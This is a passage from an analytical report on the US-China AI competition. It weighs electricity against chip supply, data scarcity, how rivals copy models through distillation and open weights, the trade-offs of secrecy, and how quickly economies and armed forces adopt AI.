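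Bryant reports that developers have not broken ground on half of the large projects announced for 2026. This shows that timetables are slipping, but not how long the delays are or how much local opposition contributes to them compared with shortages of equipment or money. Companies building their first data centre account for almost half of the American pipeline, so some of these projects might have failed anywhere.

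### Why China's power stations might decide the contest

According to Yew and Wen, Elon Musk expects China to end up with far more computing power than everyone else, partly because it already generates more electricity than America and is building new power stations much faster. His prediction requires China to make or buy enough chips. After that, each country's computing would depend on its power supply, and a country that had already built its power stations and lines would pull ahead of one that was still applying for permits.

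China could keep this advantage because, according to Kalra and colleagues, its government builds infrastructure before there is a market for it. It ran long power lines to remote provinces and made eastern provinces take the electricity whatever it cost, whereas American developers usually wait until they can see a profit. OpenAI has likewise warned Washington of an "electron gap" with China, though this is partly lobbying, since OpenAI also wants faster permits and more power stations.

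CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the narrower premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether China could take advantage of that constraint.

Xie argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, like steel or aluminium, so customers will choose the cheapest. Since he considers electricity the main cost of running them, he expects the country with the cheapest power to win.

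### Why it might not

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kWh, which costs about $700 million at 8 cents per kWh and $175 million at 2 cents. OpenAI's flagship 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. Spread over four years, that is more than $8 billion a year, so switching from 8-cent to 2-cent power would cut the combined cost of the site and its electricity by only about 6%. Xie would be right if hardware became more than 90% cheaper per gigawatt, or if owners had already paid for their chips and were deciding only whether to keep them running.

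Companies will pay a large premium to get power sooner because, on the same figures, leaving a gigawatt of hardware idle for a year wastes roughly twelve times as much money as the electricity would have cost. Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will delay American data centres by months rather than years. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW site into operation in 122 days, and Li describes a Texas site where Amazon is developing a data centre beside a private 7.65 GW gas plant.

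In the short run, AI companies can get more turbines only by outbidding other buyers, because manufacturers can't quickly make more. There is evidence that this is happening. Jaffe quotes the head of Siemens Energy as saying that demand from data centres and the United States has led many other customers to put off their decisions. AI companies can probably get most of what they need this way, but everyone else who wants a power plant will increasingly have to pay more or wait longer.

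American companies can also build abroad. The Carnegie model from the previous section ranked the United Arab Emirates slightly ahead of the United States for a new data centre. But computing capacity in another country is less secure in a crisis. An April 2026 analysis of the war in Iran, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

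The most important reply is that electricity does nothing for AI without chips to use it. China is short of chips, and Epoch AI points out that it would still be short of them with unlimited power.

### One country short of power, one short of chips

Suppose countries A and B have equally efficient chips. Country A has chips that need 30 GW but power for only 20 GW, the one-third shortfall that Morgan Stanley forecasts. Country B has power for 60 GW but chips that need only 3 GW. Each country's working capacity is the smaller of its two figures.

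| | A's working capacity | B's working capacity | A's capacity relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 GW | 3 GW | 6.7 times |
| B doubles its power | 20 GW | 3 GW | 6.7 times |
| B doubles its chips | 20 GW | 6 GW | 3.3 times |
| A finds another 10 GW | 30 GW | 3 GW | 10 times |
| B gets all the chips it can power | 20 GW | 60 GW | one-third |

A's power shortage leaves a third of its chips idle. But B gains nothing from its surplus power until it gets more chips, and it would need almost seven times as many to match A. If B could get chips without restriction, its surplus power would put it far ahead. Musk's prediction is about the case in the last row of the table, and Epoch AI's reply is about the case in the first.

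Even now, B can use its surplus electricity to run less efficient chips. If its chips need three times as much electricity as A's to do the same work, B can supply 9 GW instead of 3, and if its electricity costs a third as much, its bill will be no higher than A's would be for the same computing. Cheap power can therefore make up for the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, which helps China use them, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

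### When power would become decisive

If a country's computing grows g-fold a year and the work done per watt grows e-fold, then after n years its AI needs

power = starting power × (g/e)ⁿ

The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so its share of the 30 GW needed worldwide in 2025 was about 22 GW. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40% a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26%. Further gains will have to come mainly from chips and software. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies started out in efficient buildings, so they have already had the biggest savings from building design. Based on Epoch AI's factors, eliminating all cooling and electrical losses would let the same power supply run 40% more chips, but this gain could not be repeated.

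The table gives the power that American AI would need at the end of 2030.

| Growth in computing per year | Efficiency up 26% a year | Efficiency up 40% a year | Efficiency doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 170 GW | 100 GW | 17 GW |
| 2.5-fold | 660 GW | 390 GW | 66 GW |
| 3.3-fold | 2,700 GW | 1,600 GW | 260 GW |

American power stations produced an average of about 500 GW in 2025, and Epoch AI's forecast of 100 GW for AI in 2030 is about a fifth of that. The forecast implies that computing will grow only about 1.9-fold a year, well below the recent rates of 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold. If chip supply keeps growing as fast as it has, America's power shortage will be much worse than Epoch AI expects.

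McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that developers are building American data centres fast enough to need almost 30 GW a year. If the power supply kept pace, the country would have about 170 GW for AI by the end of 2030. Power would then limit AI if computing grew more than about 2.1-fold a year while efficiency improved by 40% a year, or more than threefold a year while efficiency doubled annually. Below those rates, electricity would add cost and delay but would not limit the total amount of computing.

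Even above them, it would be decisive only if China had the chips to take advantage. China has about a seventh of America's compute. If power held American growth to 2.1-fold a year, China would need about 3.1-fold growth a year for five years to catch up. In the previous section's example, where China gets 5% of new chips and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, China's stock would grow only about 2.2-fold a year on average over those five years. Electricity would not hold China back. With equally efficient chips, it would need about 170 GW, roughly two years of new wind and solar power at the 2025 rate, though other users will want much of that.

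Electricity could decide the contest only if China solved its chip problem before the United States solved its power problem. That is unlikely before 2030, because the United States can get small turbines in about two years, while China probably won't make its own advanced chip-printing machines until after 2030. The US government could also override local objections and give AI first claim on new power plants if it thought it was losing. Epoch AI estimated that a national AI project could find enough electricity for a training run far larger than any so far, and that it would run short of chips first.

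## Data and ideas: advantages that can be copied

A dataset, training method or finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so unlike a chip, it can be used in Texas and Shanghai at the same time. Whoever has the better one therefore keeps an advantage only until rivals get a copy, work it out for themselves or manage without it.

### Is there enough text?

Language models begin by learning to predict public text, such as web pages, books and code. This stage, called pre-training, gives them general knowledge and a command of language. Almost anyone can collect the text, and most of it stays useful for years, but people write new text far more slowly than companies add chips. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would be using roughly the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

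Shortages of text, and of high-quality text, already somewhat reduce what developers gain from larger pre-training runs, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Progress still kept up in 2025 because of new techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

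Developers can also reuse text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on the same text up to four times with almost no drop in performance, but further passes helped much less. Under the usual rule for using compute efficiently, model size and training text grow in proportion, so four times the text supports a run with sixteen times the compute. The largest AI data centres would take about 28 months to expand that much at their recent rate of growth.

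After that, extra compute can make up for some of the missing text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixed the text at 200 million tokens and put no limit on compute. Its best recipe trained several models separately and combined their predictions, and it needed about a fifth of the data that a standard recipe would. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) used 100 million tokens and cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 14% compared with earlier recipes. Frontier models train on at least ten thousand times as much text, so the gains may not carry over in full. If they do, a shortage of text will do less harm to the country with more compute, which is currently the United States.

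### Data that someone has to make

Models can produce some of their own training data. A model can write a million maths problems, and the developer can keep only those with verified answers. The same method works for code, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that the industry pays outside data vendors about $7 billion a year, and argues that private data will set companies apart more than chips do, because everyone can buy the same chips.

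How far this can go is disputed. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought predicts that AI will soon invent a way of learning from as few examples as people need. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, replies that much of the knowledge AI would have to learn has never been recorded. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt would fail. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* similarly argues that published scientific papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discussions behind a result.

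Reed's objection is weaker for software than for factories and laboratories, because AI companies employ software experts themselves. Large private datasets will soon lose most of their value if Davidson is right, but if Reed is right, a company like TSMC holds records that rivals cannot quickly replace and that will stay useful for as long as it uses the same processes.

Records of how customers use a model help its developer learn what people want and where the model fails. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) describes how platforms such as Amazon seem to benefit from a cycle in which data improve the service, a better service attracts users, and users supply more data. But the developer of a popular model does not always receive these records. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese models held the top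 five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. All five were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and a firm that runs such a model on its own machines need not send any records to the developer. The records also become less useful as models improve, since complaints about last year's model are of little use once its successor has stopped making the same mistakes.

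### Ukraine's combat footage

In March 2026, Ukraine began letting allies train drone software on its battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). DW reports that the collection holds more than two million hours of video and grows by over five terabytes a day. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reports that it includes millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Some images show soldiers jumping aside or drivers swerving to avoid a drone.

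The footage helps reduce drones' reliance on a radio link to the pilot. Most failed missions fail because the enemy disrupts that link, and a drone that can recognise and follow a target by itself no longer needs it. Lawfare reports that success rates are improving rapidly as manufacturers add specialised vision models. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the footage, because better cameras and more experienced crews would also raise the success rate.

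Old footage probably loses value within months, because the Ukrainian and Russian armies keep changing their drones, jammers and tactics. Ukraine has a steady supply of new footage, which other countries apart from Russia lack. China last fought a major war in 1979, and its army complains of a shortage of combat data.

Ukraine also lets partners train their models on its data through a platform that the defence ministry controls, without direct access to classified information, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The ministry can therefore trade the use of its footage for better software and still limit who copies the footage.

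### Which data are strategic?

Governments often call data "strategic" without saying what would make them so. Ding and Dafoe, two scholars of AI policy, offer a test:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the firm or military unit making the decision. Left to itself, that firm or unit invests too little or takes too many risks. Nationalisation is the degree to which one country gains or loses relative to its rivals. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are important to every army, but they are so easy to make or buy that they need no special attention from the state.

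The externality can arise in three ways. High barriers to entry may protect whoever gets ahead, as with aircraft engines. The benefits may spread across a whole economy or military, as with railways. Or a country may depend on a few suppliers who could cut it off, as Germany depended on Chilean nitrates for explosives before the First World War. Applied to data, the test gives roughly these results:

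| Data | Important? | Would firms or units neglect them? | Does one country gain over rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | yes | partly | no |
| Model-generated data | yes | no, companies pay for them | briefly |
| Customer records | mainly for business | no | somewhat |
| Battlefield footage | yes | yes | yes, if the owner controls access |
| Industrial process records | in a few industries | often | yes |

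Battlefield footage is the strongest candidate for a strategic factor, because no single unit has much reason to label its videos for the whole army and allies have few other suppliers. A strategic factor is decisive only if the rival cannot obtain or replace it in time, and Russia, the rival this footage matters most against, collects its own.

The categories have to be narrow. In 1986 the United States treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. It depended on Japan for only a few types, such as grinders for ceramics, and the limits held back new European suppliers that were reducing this dependence. A government that tried to protect "data" in general could make the same mistake.

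### How ideas and abilities reach rivals

Rivals can learn a lot from publications and even from the news that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Even a rival that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

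Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but this does not always help the developer that is behind. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

An open-weight release gives everyone the finished model, and its developer cannot take it back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by 6–10 months through most of 2025 and by 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further estimates, and *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones.

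| Test | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber benchmarks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

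The lower figures are probably too low. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If it required the open model to score higher, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six. Developers of open models also seem to tune them more heavily to public tests than developers of closed models do. Some observers think the gap has nearly closed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 on one widely used index in July 2026. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so the lag on that index was at most about three months. But Kimi K3 did poorly in government cyber tests, which suggests that the index overstated its abilities.

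Companies can also train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that an older model's outputs lose value quickly. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy.

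Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has reasons to stress how much they copied. Epoch AI, which is independent, makes a more modest estimate. It thinks distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not enough to match the roughly tenfold advantage of leading American companies. Small models also gain less from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition. Of the models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many tasks still has to do much of the reinforcement learning itself.

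Distillation fits Ding and Dafoe's test well, because a company that sells access to its model collects the fee, while its whole country bears the loss if a rival catches up. Blocking suspicious accounts helps, but Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop.

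A thief who copies a model's weights, the file of its parameters, gets the model's full abilities without having to train it. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online only about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

### What secrecy costs

Security can keep a copyable asset exclusive by making copying slow or easy to detect. A model as big as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, fills 2.8 terabytes if each parameter takes one byte. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about six hours. If the owner capped all traffic leaving its machines at a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about 26 days, and the owner would have a good chance of noticing. The cap would also delay the owner's researchers when they moved the model to another data centre.

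Ideas are harder to keep secret because researchers carry them in their heads. A laboratory can tell fewer people, but then colleagues who could have used an idea never hear of it. In the 1930s the German navy developed advanced radar but, out of rivalry, did not tell the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected attacking British bombers, but no fighters took off to intercept them.

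Whether secrecy helps a laboratory depends on how much it slows the laboratory's own research as well as its rivals' copying. Suppose a laboratory makes one useful discovery a month and rivals copy each after four months. At any time, it has four discoveries that they lack. If secrecy doubles the copying delay but slows research by a quarter, the laboratory has six. If secrecy halves the pace of research, the laboratory has only four again, and its rivals have more time to make discoveries of their own. A company can also prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it gives up revenue that would help pay for the next one.

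### Will secrecy make leads last?

People have predicted durable leads before. Some time after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a speaker on ChinaTalk said that research had moved behind closed doors, that no open model came close to even the original GPT-4, and that the gap was widening. In December 2024, DeepSeek released an open model that scored 133 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 and 129 for the version of GPT-4o released a month earlier. Leading companies did not keep their lead, even though they had published little about their methods in the meantime.

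The prediction could still come true. CFR suggests that the American lead may be growing because companies now use their own AI to develop the next generation. If these companies keep their best systems for internal use, rivals can't distil them or see what is possible, and public comparisons will understate the lead. Copying could then take much longer than the present four to ten months, especially if the new methods need more compute than rivals have.

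Some military technology has stayed exclusive for decades. Ding and Dafoe cite research which found that stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers could not give rivals the knowledge to build stealth fighters, because that knowledge was spread across whole organisations. Training a frontier model also takes a large organisation, but a rival with enough chips has so far been able to build such a model within months.

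## Deployment speed and institutions: who turns AI into usable power

If rivals can build a comparable model within months, much depends on how quickly each side puts its own model to use. Suppose Chinese models appear eight months after American ones, and an American agency takes 24 months to bring a new model into routine use while its Chinese counterpart takes 12. The Chinese agency would have the new capability working 20 months after the American release, four months before the American agency.

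The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Michael Horowitz have theories about what determines that delay. Ding, who co-wrote the test for strategic assets in the previous section, studies whole economies, and Horowitz studies armed forces.

### Ding on why wide use matters more than invention

Ding set out his theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). It has five premises.

1. Some technologies, such as steam power and computers, have uses in almost every industry. Most of the gains from such a *general-purpose technology* go to the many industries that use it, not to the one that makes it.
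2. The gains take decades to arrive, because users have to redesign their machines, buildings and jobs.
3. Inventions cross borders, so several countries have the technology at about the same time. What differs is how widely they use it.
4. Wide use requires large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to their own firm. Technical colleges, broad university courses and common standards produce them. Ding calls this skill infrastructure.
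5. The country that spreads the technology most widely enjoys faster productivity growth for decades, and its larger economy eventually supports more military power.

On Ding's view, a government should worry more about whether a medium-sized manufacturer in Ohio or Hunan employs anyone who can make an AI model useful than about backing its best laboratories and chipmakers. Putting the laboratories and chipmakers first follows from the older view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits while others catch up.

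Electrification strongly supports the premise about redesign. Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only a little over half in the early 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let managers arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work. Anyone building a new factory could use this layout immediately, but owners whose old factories still worked well had good reason to wait.

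Electrification is weaker evidence for the premise about national power. German firms were at least as strong as American ones in electrical engineering before 1914, yet the United States became the larger economic power, as Ding would expect. But the United States had overtaken Britain in output per person before motors drove half its factory machinery, so electricity cannot be the main reason for its rise. Ding gives more weight to interchangeable parts and the machine tools that made them, which American mechanical engineers spread across industries.

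The theory also describes a slow process. If two economies start out equal and one grows a percentage point faster a year, it will be about a third larger after 30 years. A gap that size can change the ranking of the great powers, but a rival has decades to notice and respond. AI would have to spread far faster than electricity did for diffusion to bring a decisive advantage.

### Horowitz on money and organisation

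Like Marshall's view of military revolutions, Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory starts from the idea that new weapons matter little until an armed force changes how it fights. Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the Prussians were the first to combine them to move armies quickly.

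Financial cost and organisational disruption then determine who makes the change. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit of hardware and on whether civilian firms already make something similar. The disruption is large if the force has to redefine its main task or take status away from the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz expects expensive innovations to favour rich states. He expects disruptive ones to favour newcomers, because old and successful organisations have more to unlearn. An innovation that is cheap and easy to absorb spreads so fast that being first brings little advantage.

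His 2010 book tests this on several cases, which Chavez, in a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, summarises.

| Innovation | Money | Organisational change | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | very high, later falling | low | A few major powers; many states that could have built them relied on American protection |
| Carrier warfare | high | high | Very few navies; most bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers |
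| Suicide bombing | low | high | al-Qaeda, but not the older Provisional IRA or the Basque group ETA |

As the middle row shows, a state that can't copy an innovation may not need to. A government that fell behind in military AI might likewise invest in jamming or deceiving its rival's systems.

Aircraft carriers are Horowitz's best-known case. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it had the world's best battleships and saw the new ship mainly as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could launch its own strikes. Later imitators found this very hard. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and in 2018, after two decades of work, the Chinese navy was only starting to become competent.

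The carrier case is good evidence that organisation decides who first uses a technology well, but weaker evidence that analysts could have picked the winner by asking which navy was least attached to its old ships. For most of the interwar period the Royal Air Force, not the navy, controlled the aircraft on British carriers. This was also an organisational obstacle, but admirals' love of battleships did not cause it. British carrier aircraft still crippled much of the Italian battle fleet at Taranto in 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor. Japan used carriers very effectively and also built the largest battleships ever. Horowitz admits that arguments from an organisation's culture risk being circular, because it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. He suggests looking at what analysts can check beforehand, such as a force's age, its research spending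 and how broadly it defines its job.

Britain, which invented the tank, also lost its lead in tank warfare. It first used tanks in 1916 and assembled an experimental mechanised force in 1927, then disbanded it. Germany could not legally own tanks until it repudiated the Treaty of Versailles in 1935, and it formed its first three armoured divisions that autumn. Less than five years later, those divisions and a few more like them helped defeat France in six weeks, although France had many good tanks. The German army had been small and professional, had lost the last war and had to rebuild from scratch, and Horowitz expects that kind of organisation to adapt.

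The Soviet Union broke up its large tank formations in 1939. It started rebuilding them after the fall of France, lost most of them in 1941, and by the summer of 1943 had tank armies that could stop and then drive back the Germans. Germany's advantage in organisation therefore lasted about three years against a rival that survived long enough to learn. The same advantage was decisive against France because the French army had no time to reorganise. The difference was mostly that the Soviets had room to retreat.

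### Biddle's argument about how armies fight

Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, goes further than Horowitz. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many soldiers it has or how good its weapons are. By 1914, firepower was so lethal that crossing open ground in a mass was suicidal. By 1918, armies had learned to survive it with what Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers use cover, spread out, move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and combine infantry with artillery and tanks. Commanders defend in depth and hold reserves. Weapons have since gained range and accuracy, but the same methods still limit how much of the force an enemy can hit.

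A better weapon can have very different effects on two opponents. Suppose a new gun raises the chance of hitting an exposed soldier from 10% to 40%. An army of 1,000 that advances in the open will lose 400 soldiers instead of 100, while an army that never exposes more than 50 at a time will lose 20 instead of 5. Biddle's publisher, Princeton University Press, goes further, saying that technological change has opposite effects depending on how armies use their forces.

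In one of Biddle's cases, Operation Goodwood in Normandy in July 1944, the British attacked with three armoured divisions, more than a thousand tanks and command of the air, but a much weaker German force stopped them because it was defending in depth. His treatment of the 1991 Gulf War is more equivocal. *Biddle* (2006), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, notes that he allows for cases where numbers or technology overwhelm skill, and that the coalition's technology would probably have beaten Iraq however its forces had fought. According to *Military Power* (2005), a scholarly review of the book, he argues that how forces are used matters as much as numbers and technology, not more. That modest version is easier to defend, and it still undermines any forecast based on equipment alone, since two armies could buy the same AI model and get very different results from it.

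### Is America or China using AI more?

Published figures on civilian use point in different directions. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects three comparisons.

| Source and date | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
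| Microsoft, November 2025 | working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is well ahead in one row, level in another and far behind in the last, partly because the rows measure different things. A firm counts as a user if one department tries a chatbot, so a country can have many firms that use AI but few workers who do. Firm size also matters. If ten of a country's 100 firms employ 60% of its workers and only those ten use AI, the adoption rate is 10% by firm and could be as high as 60% by worker.

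Comparisons between countries also depend on how use is defined. In the SAS survey, Chinese organisations were the most likely to use generative AI, but American ones were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it. Microsoft bases its estimates largely on data from its own products, with adjustments, which probably makes its figure for China less reliable because most Chinese users reach AI through domestic phone apps. Even on Microsoft's figures, China has about 150 million users and the United States 58 million. The share of people using AI is the better guide to how deeply it has entered working life, while the total number of users is the better guide to how much experience and data a country's firms are gathering.

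China has the advantage in physical infrastructure and the United States in digital infrastructure. China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States. American firms use cloud computing much more than Chinese firms do, and it lets a supplier update software for thousands of customers at once. Low cloud use slows Chinese firms down. Some American AI adoption also depends on Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

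CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has an advantage in diffusion, despite the government's "AI+" programme to put AI into every industry. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply. He also thinks the United States is better placed to train the engineers AI needs and spread them across its economy. The survey evidence is too mixed to confirm his view, but it counts against the common belief that America invents AI while China uses it.

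### The Pentagon's orders and its auditors' findings

Pete Hegseth has made speed of AI adoption official policy at the US defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the department told commanders to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables" (Department of War, 2026). New models must reach users within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. An office that refuses to share data must justify the refusal within seven days, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Seven flagship projects, from drone swarms to office software, had six months to produce a first demonstration.

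One passage, which could have come from Ding or Horowitz, calls for the department to work out how it would have designed each task if today's AI had existed then, and to rebuild the task accordingly. That is much harder than installing a model. Horowitz observes that Project Maven, which picks out objects in drone video, met little resistance because it threatened nobody's status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers without a pilot, competed with naval aviators' work, and the Pentagon did not fund its production.

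The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October on the department's progress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February 2026, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The count shows that AI is in many parts of the department, but not how many people rely on it or whether any unit now works differently. Hegseth's strategy calls for measures of usage and effect on missions, which would be far more informative.

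GAO also found problems with staffing and coordination. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for making military AI safe and trustworthy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The forum where officials discuss such problems had no settled roles or meeting schedule. The Pentagon has also repeatedly reorganised the body in charge of AI, replacing its first AI centre in 2022 and moving the successor a level further from the secretary in 2025. Individual services have their own staff for checking AI, so some of this work continues despite the seven vacancies. But the department had planned to use these checks to overcome soldiers' hesitation about AI, so the vacancies may slow adoption as well as oversight.

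### What Chinese officers write about their own army

China has no public auditor of its armed forces, so outsiders have to rely on what its officers and military researchers publish. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research concerned weapons and the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. But the review found only conceptual discussion, and no reported use, of AI to speed up those decisions or to make several autonomous systems work together. In logistics, by contrast, local units of the army, navy and air force said they were already using AI to manage warehouses.

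The articles openly acknowledge two obstacles. Chinese researchers lack real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. They propose to collect more in exercises, generate artificial data and design algorithms that can learn from small samples. Commanders also know too little about AI. One writer at an army command college stresses that users must ask suitable questions, understand a system's limits and take responsibility for what it does. The Chinese military was already worried about officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises, whom it calls the "five incapables".

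These admissions are credible because the authors had little to gain by inventing weaknesses, though researchers tend to describe a problem when they want funding to solve it. The absence of reported combat uses is weaker evidence, because the army may keep them secret and Wang and colleagues could read only the abstracts of some articles. The review also ends in July 2025, which is a long time ago in AI.

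China has also changed some of its organisations. It created an Information Support Force for military networks in April 2024, and the following year gave it a university to train technical officers. CSET found that neither China nor the United States had reorganised its forces around AI, and as far as outsiders can tell, that is still true. The American orders are more ambitious, but the shortages GAO found and those the Chinese authors describe are both largely of suitable people.

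### Do people set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation depends more on people and organisations than on the models. They give the example of a drug that takes two years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the wait for patients would fall only from ten years to eight, because testing would take as long as before.

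Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat bottlenecks such as clinical trials as permanent. They criticise people who cite these trials as if that settled the matter, and ask whether regulators could accept faster ways to test drugs. They are equally critical of those who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also had large effects without acting on their own.

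*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to that essay, suggests that people like the comparison because they want it to be true. The most serious objection is that AI, unlike electricity, might do much of the work of reorganising the firms that adopt it. A capable agent might clean up a firm's data, write the software that connects its systems, draft new procedures and train the staff. Ding's premise about engineers would then weaken, since AI could do the engineers' work. If an old organisation still refused to change, a new one with a handful of people and thousands of agents could take its customers.

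How much this would help depends on which part of adoption takes the most time. The example below uses real steps with invented figures.

| Months needed to | Old organisation | Old organisation with agents | New organisation with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| connect data and software | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| redesign jobs and train staff | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| test and get permission | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| settle who loses posts or budget | 12 | 12 | 0 |
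| Total | 42 | 25 | 15 |

Agents cut the technical work from a year to a month, but the old organisation is still only about 40% faster because agents cannot settle budget disputes or sign approvals. The new organisation avoids the disputes but takes longer to get licences. In software or advertising it would need hardly any licences and could start within months, but in banking, medicine or electricity supply, getting licensed might take years.

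Armed forces are even harder to bypass. No start-up can compete with a national army for its job, so an army usually discovers that it has fallen behind by losing a war. A government can create a new service alongside the old ones, as Ukraine did for drones in 2024, but the new service needs people and money that could have gone elsewhere.

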